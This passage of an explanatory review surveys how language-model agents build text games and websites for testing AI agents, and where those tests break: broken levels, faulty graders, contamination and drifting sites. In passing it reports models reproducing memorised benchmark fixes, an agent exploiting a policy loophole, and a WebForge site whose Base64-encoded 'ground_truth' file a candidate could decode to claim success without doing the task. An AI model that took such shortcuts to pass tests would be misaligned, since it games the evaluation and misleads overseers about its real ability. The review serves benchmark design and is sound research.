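# Interactive test environments generated by language model agents: how they are built and checked, and where circularity enters

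## What a generated test environment is and why models are used to build them

A generated test environment is an interactive program, such as a text game or a website, that a language model has built for testing AI agents. An agent here is a language model connected to tools or commands so that it can act over many turns. For example, it might open a page, read what comes back and choose its next action. Many well-known tests of language models instead pose a question, take one answer and compare it with a key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, contrasts such single-turn tests with multi-turn ones, in which the agent changes the environment as it works and an early mistake can spoil later steps.

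The agent under test is the candidate. The environment is the program or simulator that holds a state, accepts the candidate's actions and returns observations. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the code or model that determines whether the candidate succeeded and assigns a score. For many tasks, the grader should check the environment's final state rather than the candidate's own account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

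### The formal description, and a game with a key and a door

Researchers describe environments using the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) used it for text games. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also covers websites, terminals and software tools, uses nearly the same version. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the candidate sees only part of the state.

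A small invented game can illustrate every part. The candidate starts in a study. A key lies in a closed desk drawer, and a locked door leads north to a hall. The candidate wins by entering the hall within six actions.

| Part | Meaning | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Everything that is true at a given moment | Where the candidate stands, whether the drawer is open, where the key is, whether the door is locked, how many actions are gone |
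| Actions (A) | What the candidate may do | Open drawer, take key, unlock door, go north, look |
| Transition rule (T) | Gives the next state from the current state and the action | "Unlock door" works if the candidate holds the key; otherwise only the action count changes |
| Observations (Ω, O) | The possible messages, and the rule that selects one | A description of the study that leaves out the key while the drawer is closed |
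| Reward (R) | A number returned after each action | 1 on entering the hall, 0 otherwise |
| Discount (γ) | Makes later rewards count for less | Useful in training; a pass-or-fail test can ignore it |
| End condition | Stops the run | The candidate enters the hall or uses its sixth action |

The shortest route takes four actions: open the drawer, take the key, unlock the door, go north. That sequence is a reference solution, a known series of actions that should earn full marks. A candidate that tries the door first and then looks around can still win, but it has no spare moves left. The state has to include the action count. Otherwise, the same action in the same state would sometimes end the run and sometimes not, and the Markov assumption would fail.

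A candidate that can observe only part of the environment's state has to rely on memory. Côté and colleagues point out that a game may print "taken" whether the player has picked up a key or an apple, and that a locked chest looks the same whether or not the player has seen the right key. The same problem occurs outside games. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of a computer but may print nothing.

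A level is one concrete starting state and goal within an environment. Hiding the key under a rug makes a new level, while adding a rule that keys snap after one use makes a new environment. The winning condition is the test that defines success, here that the candidate stands in the hall. Published tests have the same parts on a larger scale. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which builds websites for testing browser agents, allows 50 browser actions per task. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) allows 500 steps in each of 25 text adventures from the 1980s company Infocom, and gives partial credit based on how many of a game's necessary milestones the candidate reached.

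### Why fixed tests wear out

Making test material by hand takes a lot of labor. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge long computer-use tasks, professional annotators designed pairs of tasks and recorded themselves doing them, without any help from AI. Each of the 850 recordings took 4 hours to make and 1.7 hours for a first review, and a further check brought the total to about 5,060 hours. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes test tasks for personal assistants. Each accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours. The two jobs are different, and people still checked every STAGE-Claw task, so the real saving is smaller than these figures suggest. Cost also limited STAGE-Claw to 40 tasks.

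A test can also stop telling candidates apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet observed. Their index takes the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and divides it by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ), and index = exp(−R²)

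Here n is the number of test items, and the inner square root of n keeps very large tests from dominating. For a test of 400 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, the standard error is about 10 points, R is about 0.39 and the index is about 0.86, which the study classes as high saturation. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), though the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Larger tests looked less saturated, partly because the formula includes n.

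Contamination is a separate problem, in which the model being tested has already seen the test during training. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software repair tasks, each reviewed by three experts before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

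Tests on live websites go out of date even if no model has seen them, because the sites change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, found that some of the 100 public reference answers in a competition no longer matched the sites. Sites also put up barriers against automated visitors, and *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that these will get stricter.

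Patching the tasks creates a new problem, because teams that patch them separately end up reporting scores from different tests under the same name. WebVoyager is a widely used live-site test, but its creators have not actively maintained it, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) documents how other teams changed it. Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. Skyvern made tasks easier, in one case by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

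Drift does not always change how agents compare. The judge in *EverydayBench* (2026) checks each claim an agent makes against the live page at the time of judging. When the researchers judged the same recorded runs again after 20 and 30 days, the scores changed, but the agents' relative standing stayed largely stable. Drift is therefore most harmful when a test stores fixed answers or a reader treats the score as an absolute measure of ability.

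Researchers can use saved snapshots or working replicas of websites instead. Xue and colleagues note that snapshots are incomplete, which confines the candidate to the recorded path, and that replicas of modern sites take so much work to build that few exist. Yuan and colleagues add that replicas lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of real sites. Yuan and colleagues describe a "benchmark trilemma" between realism, reproducibility and scale, and propose generated websites as the solution.

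### A benchmark as a process

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a "data generating process" rather than a list of questions. Researchers can run the process again when old instances leak into training data, or run it with a stronger model when the old instances become too easy. For the paper's benchmark, gg-bench, OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games at a cost of $1,162, and 126 of the games survived filtering.

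The proposal depends on models being able to write tasks that they cannot solve. There is some evidence that they can, since o1 won only 36% of its matches in the games it had written. But using the same model to write a test and take it introduces circularity, which means that the test depends on the models it is meant to measure.

The saturation study gives the idea mixed support. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests periodically, but they also found that expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. The fully synthetic benchmarks were mostly unsaturated but too new to judge. Regeneration seems a surer remedy for contamination than for saturation, because more key-and-door levels of the same kind will not separate strong candidates that already solve them every time.

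### Where environments come from

Environments come from four sources, which differ mainly in what supplies the transition rule. The oldest source is people, who wrote the Infocom games, for example. These games are rich, and a single game can take a human player more than 30 hours and hundreds of precise actions. But there are a limited number of them, and people can't quickly write many more.

A procedural generator is an ordinary program, written by people, that assembles levels from fixed parts. The usual example is TextWorld, which Côté and colleagues built for training and evaluation. The user sets parameters such as the number of rooms and the length of the quest. According to *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021), the program then lays out a map by random walk and chains its rules forward or backward to verify that a player can complete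 the task. A grammar turns the resulting state into prose. *BALROG* (2024) tested language models on three TextWorld games, with difficulty set by the number of rooms, obstacles and distracting side rooms.

Such a generator is limited by the parts it has to combine. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) lists three goals available in TextWorld (cook a meal, collect coins, find a treasure) and notes that the engine's vocabulary limits the number of scenarios. TextWorld has built-in rules for keys and locked doors, so it could generate thousands of levels that use them, but someone would have to program passwords before it could generate a door that opens to a spoken one.

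A language model can write that door in a few lines of code. In gg-bench, WebForge and AutoEnv, a system that generates varied worlds from scratch, a model writes the whole environment as code, and this author model supplies new rules as well as new levels. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, give three reasons why code suits this work. A machine can execute it and check the result, people and programs can inspect it when something fails, and it keeps its state from one step to the next. Once the code exists, it can apply the transition rule without the author model. The author model can make mistakes in the code, such as writing an "unlock" command that never checks whether the candidate holds the key.

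The remaining source does without a program for the rules. A language model plays the environment itself, turn by turn. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* defines such a simulator, a "language world model", by the formula

ô_{t+1} ~ p_θ( · | d, h_t, a_t )

The model, with parameters θ, takes a description d of the environment, the history h_t and the candidate's latest action a_t, and predicts the next observation. In this simple form nothing stores whether the drawer is open, so the model has to infer it from the text so far and can get it wrong. But developers don't need to write new code to handle a password, a bribe or a crowbar. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares such models' predictions with observations recorded from real environments in seven domains.

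### Training use and evaluation use

Much of this technique was developed for training agents. Li and colleagues introduce automatic synthesis mainly as a way to obtain training environments at scale, and one of their leading examples, Agent World Model, generates code and databases for agents to train on. WebForge and gg-bench are for evaluation. The same program could be used for either purpose, but the consequences of a fault in it depend on which.

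Suppose the author model forgets to put the key in the drawer. The level is now a broken task, one that no candidate can complete whatever its ability. In training, a popular method called group relative policy optimization has the model attempt the same task several times and rates each attempt against the group:

Â_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and δ is a small constant. Without a key, every attempt earns 0, so μ and every Â_i are 0. The computing time is wasted, but the rewards don't change the model for better or worse. A false pass, where the grader accepts a wrong result, is worse because training then reinforces the wrong behaviour. The developers can still detect that behaviour by testing the finished model elsewhere.

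A test score has no such safeguard. If 10 levels out of 100 can't be completed because they lack a key, a perfect candidate scores 90%, and anyone who takes that score as a measure of its ability will wrongly conclude that it fails one time in ten. The error can't be detected from the score alone. Anthropic advises suspicion when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, because the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. False fails, where the grader rejects a correct result, can be harder to spot. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result.

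SWE-bench Verified shows how large the error can become, even in a test that people built and checked by hand. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 tasks. Many of the flawed tasks rejected correct repairs, which lowered scores, but contamination raised them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to supply a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for.

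## How a coding agent writes a text game

To serve as a test, the key-and-door game needs written instructions for the candidate and a program that applies the rules. A model that writes both can easily make them inconsistent. gg-bench and AutoEnv are both intended for evaluation. In gg-bench, a model answers three requests in turn and never runs its own code. AutoEnv instead uses coding agents, language models that can run the programs they write, read the error messages and edit the files.

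### Three requests in gg-bench

Verma and colleagues first asked o1 for the rulebook of a new two-player, turn-based game that people could play on a command line. They specified that the game should be simple to code, end quickly, have no draws and let a skilled player consistently beat an unskilled one, which makes the later steps easier. It should also not resemble Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe or chess. o1 answered this request 1,000 times, each time without seeing its earlier answers.

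For the second request, o1 received one of the rulebooks and wrote a Python program for it. The program had to follow the conventions of Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, and contain four functions:

- `reset` sets up the starting position.
- `step` applies a move and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the game is over.
- `render` returns the current position as text.
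- `valid_moves` lists the moves that a player may make now.

The request included a complete tic-tac-toe program as an example, which guided style and also clarified an error in the instructions. The published instructions specify a reward of −10 when a player makes "a valid move". This must be an error for "an invalid move", because the example returns −10 when a player chooses an occupied square.

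For the third request, o1 received the rulebook and the program and wrote a list of what each action means. The candidate needs this list because the program accepts moves only as numbers. The average rulebook was about 1,860 tokens (word fragments) long, the average program was 127 lines, and the average action list was 124 tokens.

The total bill of $1,162 comes to $1.16 per game attempted, or about $9.22 for each of the 126 games that passed filtering. This covers only o1's writing, not the training of an opponent for each game. Having o1 play the finished benchmark, with 30 matches in each game, cost $2,547, more than writing the games did.

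### Number Duel: three texts that have to agree

In Number Duel, one of the games o1 wrote, each player starts with the numbers from 1 to N (the recommended N is 10). One player attacks and the other defends. Both choose a number and then reveal it. If the attacker's number is higher, the attacker captures the defender's number and keeps their own. The first player to capture all the opponent's numbers wins.

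The program numbers its moves from 0 to N − 1, because Python counts from zero. The action list correctly states that index i plays the number i + 1, so to play 3, a candidate must answer 2. If o1 had written that index i plays the number i, a candidate trying to play 3 would answer 3, and the program would play 4. In the sample round, 3 is a legal index and a 4 still captures the 2, so no error message would appear.

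Two people at a table can reveal their numbers together, but `step` accepts one move at a time, so the program has to store the attacker's number and hide it until the defender has chosen. It has to hide the number in both the numerical observation, which the trained opponent uses, and the text from `render`, which the candidate reads. Number Duel's numerical observation has 2N + 1 entries, just enough for one entry per number for each player and one for the current role, so it has no room for the attacker's pending choice.

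At the start of a match, the candidate receives the rulebook and the action list. On each turn it also receives the current position and the legal moves. It never sees the program, which alone determines who wins, so a coding mistake could make a candidate lose even if it follows the rulebook perfectly. Verma and colleagues read the code of ten randomly chosen games and played them, and all ten matched their rulebooks. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if a quarter of the games had mismatches, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

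They found one shortcut, in Divide and Conquer, where players take turns dividing a shared number by one of its prime factors. The program contains a fixed list of primes up to 50, so a very large starting number could cause an error. But the candidate can read about this limit in the action list, so at least the candidate and the program use the same rules.

### An opponent that learns from the program

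o1 wrote the games but not anyone to play against. Verma and colleagues trained an opponent for each game through self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays both sides and learns from the results. It earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training lasts a million steps. For the first 250,000, the agent plays against random moves. After that it plays against earlier versions of itself, with a new version saved every 250,000 steps. The agent also makes some moves at random so that it tries things it would otherwise avoid. At first all its moves are random, and by the end about one in ten is.

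The training method, proximal policy optimization, maximizes the average of this quantity:

L = min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

Here r is the probability the updated agent gives a move, divided by the probability it gave before the update. Â estimates how much better the move turned out than expected, and ε is 0.2. If a move went well, making it more likely increases the objective, but only up to 1.2 times its earlier probability. This limit prevents a few lucky games from drastically changing the agent's strategy.

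During a match, the opponent also looks ahead by simulating 100 games from the current position and choosing the move that the simulations visited most. The researchers played the four saved versions against each other, found the pair with the most lopsided results and used the loser, deliberately avoiding the strongest opponent available. They kept a game only if the winner of that pair won more than 80% of the time, which shows that the opponent can be beaten.

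This opponent's skill doesn't depend on how well o1 plays, which removes one possible source of circularity. But the opponent learns by playing the program, without reading the rulebook. If the program and the rulebook disagree, a candidate that prepares from the rulebook faces an opponent that has mastered different rules.

Training a separate opponent for each game is slow, but a stricter interface can make it unnecessary. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes game programs with a fixed set of functions for the legal actions, the next state, the player to move, the rewards and what each player can see. A standard search program can then play any such game without training, if the code is correct. Games with hidden information need one more function, which samples a complete history consistent with what a player has seen. In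 Number Duel, the defender's search would use this function to sample numbers the attacker might have chosen.

### AutoEnv: a specification before the code

In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well agents learn across environments with very different rules. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the environments. Each starts from a theme, which a model expands into a description of the goals, rules, state variables and rewards. The model then converts the description into a specification in YAML, a text format made of labels and values. Coding agents then write the program.

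One published specification describes a version of Connect Four. It sets a board of six rows and seven columns, a limit of 40 steps, a single action (drop a disk into a column) and a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. It also includes a template for the text the candidate will read, in which 1 marks the candidate's disks and 2 the opponent's. The opponent, which needs no training, wins immediately if it can, blocks the candidate if the candidate is about to win, and otherwise picks a column at random.

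The program has three layers, each built on the one before:

| Layer | What it contains | In Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| BaseEnv | The state, actions, transition rule, rewards and end condition | Where a disk lands and whether four are in a row |
| ObsEnv | Which parts of the state the candidate may observe | The full board and the opponent's last move |
| SkinEnv | How the observation looks to the candidate | A text grid of 0s, 1s and 2s |

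When the candidate acts, the program runs the layers in order. It updates the state, calculates the reward, adds one to the step count, selects what the candidate may observe and turns that into text or an image.

The agents also write a level generator, which produces starting states, and a validator, which checks each level (for example, whether the candidate can reach the goal) and estimates the highest possible reward. AutoEnv tries to make 15 levels per environment, and how much they differ depends on the game. Every Connect Four level begins with an empty board, and the specification varies only how randomly the opponent plays, from 0 to 10%.

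The coding agents then test and repair the program in a loop. They load it, reset it, take a step and call the level generator and validator. If anything fails, they read the error message, edit the code and try again, up to 40 times. AutoEnv rejects an environment that still fails after that. The template printed in the paper contains a mistake that this loop can catch. Its `step` function passes the new state to `done`, but the printed version of `done` doesn't accept that input. Python would stop with an error on the first move unless the agents had replaced `done`.

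The average cost was $4.12 per environment. About two-thirds of the 100 attempts passed every check, so a usable environment cost around $6.30. This is less than the $9.22 for gg-bench, but the two projects used different models and filters, so the comparison is rough.

A person reviewed 25 of the 100 themes before any code existed and pointed out gaps, and a model then rewrote each theme. The environments built from these themes were cheaper, at $3.48 compared with $4.33 for the rest (presumably without counting the reviewer's time). One theme began as a short paragraph about a dream with strange rooms, colored doors and a portal. The rewritten version sets a limit of 40 steps, swaps the red and blue doors in anti-gravity rooms and requires a key to activate the portal. It is far easier to code but still inconsistent, because every room has between one and three doors, yet the candidate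 loses immediately on entering a room with no exits.

### Changing the wording while keeping the rules

Because the layers are separate, researchers can change one without changing the others. They can hide part of the board to see how much a candidate depends on full information, replace the text with pictures, or rename things.

Zhang and colleagues used this to study environments with misleading names, in which poison might restore health and water might reduce it. Eight of the 36 environments in their final set have such names. A candidate has to discover the rules by trying things, since its knowledge of ordinary words will mislead it. Surprisingly, the seven models they tested did better on these eight environments, averaging 40.7% of the estimated maximum reward, compared with 34.9% on the others.

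The misleading environments also had different rules, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The researchers therefore took environments with ordinary names and reversed only the wording, keeping the same rules and rewards. Performance fell by 68.8%, which shows that misleading names do make a task harder. The researchers conclude that the original eight were probably simpler games. The instructions may also have affected the results. Those for one deceptive grid world include a warning that things may not behave as they appear to, and a candidate without such a warning would have less reason to experiment.

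A similar experiment would be harder to run in gg-bench. Each game's program produces its own text, and the rulebook and action list use the same names, so the experimenter would have to change all three consistently.

### ByteSized32: what error messages can repair

Researchers had tried having models write whole text games two years earlier. *ByteSized32* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2023) used game writing to test how well GPT-4 could turn its knowledge of everyday situations into a working simulation.

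ByteSized32 presents 32 Python games about tasks such as washing dishes or boiling water, averaging 618 lines each. GPT-4 received one of these games as an example, along with a specification for a new game. The specification listed the task, the necessary objects and actions, some distractors (things that are irrelevant or get in the way) and an outline of the solution. GPT-4 wrote six games for each of 16 specifications, using a different example each time, for a total of 96. Without an example, it tended to write games with fewer possible states and no consistent set of functions.

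The researchers scored the games in four ways:

- Technical validity: whether the program runs without errors. A script tried sequences of up to three actions, with a cap on how many it tried for each verb.
- Specification compliance: whether the game contains the required objects, actions and distractors. GPT-4 answered true-or-false questions about the code.
- Physical realism: whether the game respects basic facts, such as having to open a fridge before taking something out. GPT-4 judged 100 short action sequences per game.
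- Winnability: whether any sequence of actions wins. A person played each game, because a GPT-4 agent missed about half of the winnable ones.

At first, 28% of the games ran without errors. After up to three rounds in which GPT-4 received Python's error messages and rewrote the program, 57% did. The share of winnable games rose much less, from 30% to 38%. This makes sense because Python reports a crash but not a key missing from a drawer. One game made the player put the soil back into a hole before placing a treasure box inside it, and another let the player carry water without a container, but neither mistake causes an error message.

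Each of the 32 original games had its own copy of the same basic code. *ByteSized32Refactored* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) moved that code into a shared library with seven basic classes, including containers, devices and the player. This cut the collection from about 20,000 lines to 10,000 and the average game from 6,792 tokens to 2,896. As a result, 44 example games fit into GPT-4o's context window instead of 18, though the experiments still used one example at a time.

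The new structure helped in some ways and hurt in others:

| Share of generated games that | GPT-4, original examples | GPT-4o, original examples | GPT-4o, refactored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without errors after two rounds of repair | 51% | 80% | 55% |
| Are winnable after all repairs | 38% | 34% | 54% |
| Include the required distractors after all repairs | 19% | 53% | 28% |

With the shared library, GPT-4o wrote fewer games that ran but more that a player could win. A likely reason is that GPT-4o had to use classes it had not written, which gave it more ways to cause an error. When it used them correctly, though, it got containers and devices that already worked.

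The first two columns show that GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4 at writing programs that ran, but no better at writing games that could be won. Both models are long out of date, so these percentages are no guide to what current models can do. But an agent that repairs its code only in response to error messages still gets no signal when a game is impossible to win, so AutoEnv needs a validator as well as a repair loop.

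### Free code and game description languages

Python can express any rule that a computer can apply. Zhang and colleagues preferred ordinary code to an established planning language partly because code handles running scores and continuous quantities more easily. But this flexibility also means an agent can write a game that loops forever, crashes or lets the player open a locked door without a key.

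The alternative is a game description language, a small language used only to define games. An existing engine handles movement, collisions and turns, so the author only declares what the game contains. The best-known example is the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which can represent two-dimensional arcade, action and puzzle games such as Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Sokoban, according to *General Video Game Rule Generation* (2019). A VGDL game has four parts: the types of object, the text characters that represent them on the map, what happens when two objects touch, and the conditions for winning or losing.

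The key and door fit this format well. The player has one form without the key and another with it. Touching the key changes the player into the form with the key, and only that form can pass through the door. The engine updates the player's position, so the author can't forget to do it. Number Duel fits badly because it has no map and no collisions.

A restricted language prevents malformed rules but still allows wrong ones. Hu, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Game Generation via Large Language Models*, asked models to write a maze in VGDL. The player wins when no goals remain, so touching the goal has to remove it. `killSprite` removes the first object named, so the correct rule is `goal avatar > killSprite`. The models kept writing `avatar goal > killSprite`, which removes the player and makes the maze impossible to win. When GPT-4 was given a description of the grammar and complete example games,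 the engine accepted all ten mazes it wrote, but none of them worked.

Telling the models about the mistake did not fix it. Hu and colleagues suspected that the models were following English word order, so they added a command to the game language, `removeSprite`, that removes the second object named. With the same kind of prompt and this command, all ten of GPT-4's mazes were correct.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models on 118 existing games written in VGDL, many of them modeled on arcade or independent games. It leaves having models design new games to future work. At each step, the model being tested receives a map made of text characters and the rules in English. A program translates those rules directly from the VGDL, so the game and its rulebook have the same source. In gg-bench, by contrast, o1 writes each game's program from its rulebook, so the two can differ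 in any game.

But this only works if the translation is right. The paper's example translates `avatar key > killSprite` into a sentence in which the key disappears and the player obtains it, but under the rule Hu and colleagues describe, that line removes the player. Either the printed example or the translation is wrong, and the mistake is the same one GPT-4 made. An error in a translator could affect many games at once, though fixing it would correct them all.

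*Regular Games* (2025) presents a restricted language that can describe any turn-based game, including those with chance and hidden information, so it could express Number Duel. The core language is minimal, and a more convenient language built on it is meant for both human designers and automatic generation.

| Form | What it can express | Errors it prevents | Errors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
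| Free Python, as in gg-bench | Any rules a program can apply | None by itself | Crashes, endless games, wrong rules, a rulebook that doesn't match |
| YAML specification, then Python, as in AutoEnv | The same | Missing or badly formed parts of the specification | Code that departs from the specification |
| VGDL | Two-dimensional games in which objects move and collide | Malformed rules, and new bugs in movement or collision code | Valid rules with the wrong effect, unwinnable levels |
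| Regular Games | Turn-based games, including chance and hidden information | Malformed rules | Valid rules with the wrong effect, unwinnable levels |

Developers can also restrict the model while it writes. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a system that lets a model produce only scripts that fit a set template and won't crash the game. The system creates new abilities during play in a dungeon game made for human players. The method gives up some expressiveness, and a model can still reach a point where it produces repetition or junk.

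Models have also seen far less text in a specialized language than in Python, so they need more help with it. In *Real-Time World Crafting*, Drake and Dong (2025) studied a spell-making game for human players and found that models needed worked examples to write the more complex scripts in the game's own language.

Even so, small languages have advantages for testing. *ScriptDoctor* (2025) studies how models write games in PuzzleScript, a language designed for puzzle games. Hundreds of designers have used it to make thousands of games, not all of them puzzles. Complete games are short, and a search program can test them automatically. Researchers also know roughly which PuzzleScript games have been published, so they can check whether a model's game copies an existing one. This is much harder with Python because models' training data contains so many small Python games.

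## How agents build websites to test browser agents

A website is harder to write than a text game because it has more parts that must be consistent with each other. A text game can keep its state in one program and print a sentence after each command. A shopping site needs pages, links between them, stored records of products and prices, and forms that let a visitor change those records. It also needs a browser to display the pages and let the candidate click on them. The candidate usually receives a screenshot, the page's document object model (DOM), or both. The DOM is the browser's structured record of the page's buttons, fields and text.

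The browser can also affect whether an action works. On one WebForge site, an agent typed a date into a booking form, but the form read the year as 516 and priced the venue at $0. After several failed attempts, the agent retyped the date and clicked on another field, and the price updated. Gemini 3 Pro's score on WebForge's tasks also depended on screenshots, falling from 75.9% to 59.2% when Yuan and colleagues supplied only the DOM.

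Early web environments lacked most of this complexity. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes MiniWoB, one of the first, as a set of small self-contained pages that each test an agent on a single control, such as a slider. Later projects such as WebArena hosted realistic websites on researchers' own machines but covered only a few kinds of site, and coding agents could build many more kinds.

### Planning a wedding booking

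WebForge starts from one of seven domains, such as consumer transactions, and a difficulty level from 1 to 3. Gemini 3 Pro drafts a task at a temperature of 2.0 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). Claude Opus 4.5 then checks and revises the draft at a temperature of 1.0, and has to change at least 30 to 50% of it. Drafting is meant to produce varied ideas, and revision is meant to make them workable.

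Yuan and colleagues follow one consumer task through the whole process. A user wants to book a venue called Grand Estate Gardens for a wedding in May 2026, with 80 guests and premium catering. The date has to fall in one of the cheaper price tiers, and the white roses have to be in full bloom. A color-coded calendar shows the prices and a chart shows the bloom times, so the candidate has to read both images to find the dates that meet both conditions.

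| | Draft | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 7 | 8, including a review page before confirmation |
| Affordable dates | May 15–31 | May 15–31 |
| White roses at their peak | May 12–18 | May 13–19 |
| Dates that satisfy both | May 15–18 | May 15–19 |
| Further condition | None | A Saturday if possible, which leaves May 16 |
| Total cost | $3,500 + 80 × $85 = $10,300 | ($3,200 + 80 × $90) × 1.1 = $11,440 |

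The 1.1 in the revised total is a 10% service fee. The plan lists this fee as hidden information and the calculation as one reason for rating the task's reasoning hard. But the finished booking form adds the fee and displays the total, so a candidate only has to copy it. Finding the right date still takes some reasoning, though the site is a little easier than its plan suggests.

### From the plan to a working site

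The generation agent first visited three real wedding websites. It borrowed the look of one's homepage, the layout of another's search results and the tone of the third's information pages. It then produced 21 files: eight pages, ten images and three files of code and data. It got the photographs from an image generator and web searches, but drew the price calendar and the bloom chart with Python scripts. The scripts matter because the answer depends on exact dates, and an image generator could easily color the wrong day.

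The site is static, so a browser can open its files directly without a server. A real venue's site would store a booking in a database on its server, but WebForge's sites use localStorage, a small store that the browser keeps for each website. When the candidate fills in the form, a script can save the date, number of guests and catering choice there, and the review page can read them back.

A static site also has to contain its own answer. A real venue's server can create a confirmation code after someone books, but a static site's files must include the code from the start. WebForge stores it in Base64, which Yuan and colleagues describe as encryption, but anyone can decode Base64 without a key. The data file also labels the correct values "ground_truth". The ordinary pages don't show this file to the candidate, but a candidate that opened it could decode the answer without booking anything.

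### Adding missing pages and interruptions

The first version of the site had only the pages the task needed, and links such as "Blog" and "About Us" did nothing. A refinement agent compared the site with a list of quality rules, planned repairs and carried them out. It added ten pages, including a blog, a login page and a privacy policy, which brought the total to 31 files. It also replaced the browser's built-in alert boxes with messages on the page, because an alert can block an automated browser until someone dismisses it.

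Some of these repairs make the site look larger than it is. The search results list five venues, but four of them lead to the same "Content Unavailable" page. A search for something else returns the same five venues. The site can support a task that names the venue in advance, but not one that requires the candidate to compare venues.

The refinement agent then added interruptions. A cookie notice appears one second after a page loads, and a pop-up offering a private tour appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. The rules also require simulated network delays. Yuan and colleagues argue that test sites without interruptions make agents look more robust than they are. This is plausible, but their experiments don't show how much the interruptions change scores, because they remove screenshots and pipeline stages but never the interruptions.

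The pop-up also makes the site slightly less repeatable, because it appears after a new random delay of between 5 and 15 seconds. The same candidate could encounter it at the search box in one run and halfway through the booking form in the next. A fixed delay would have kept the interruption without this variation.

A fourth agent replays each solution in a real browser, and WebForge discards tasks that fail.

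### VeriEnv: recreating existing websites

WebForge uses real sites for inspiration, while VeriEnv tries to recreate particular ones. Chae, Park and Ritter built VeriEnv to train agents, partly because an agent that explores a live site can disturb other users or get blocked (*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, 2026). A coding agent running GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a site and writes pages, a server and a database that imitate it. The agent then explores the copy in a browser, reports bugs with screenshots and fixes them. The average copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60, including the tasks.

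The coding agent also writes a Python SDK, a set of functions that lets other programs query the site's data. A model uses the SDK to write roughly 50 tasks per site, each with a checker. One task on a copy of an apartment website is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. A short program uses the SDK to get the Columbus listings sorted by price, takes the first one and puts its name and price into the checker.

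The checker and the site therefore use the same data, so the expected answer doesn't depend on a model's guess. But the SDK doesn't click on anything, so it can return the cheapest apartment even if the sort button on the page is broken. The task will then look valid even though a candidate can't complete it in the intended way.

Chae and colleagues had four graduate students examine a sample of the sites and tasks. Navigation and forms always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time. The students judged 90% of the tasks to be executable and 76% of the checkers to be correct. Each student examined 15 examples, and two students examined each example, so these percentages come from only about 30 examples.

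The most common checker error came from resetting the database, which filled the site with new random data while the checker still tested for the old answer. Such a reset may explain why the paper gives two expected answers to the same question in the apartment task, "Reed-Hill Apartments" in one place and "The Charles at Bexley" in another. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

It is also unclear how many working sites VeriEnv has. The main statistics list 149 websites and 7,400 tasks, but the error analysis starts with 136 candidate websites. Of these, 39 failed, and the researchers trained their agents on the remaining 97. At 50 tasks each, 97 sites would have about 4,850 tasks. The larger figures are best read as the size of the whole collection, which may include sites that don't work.

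### AutoWebWorld: one specification for pages and paths

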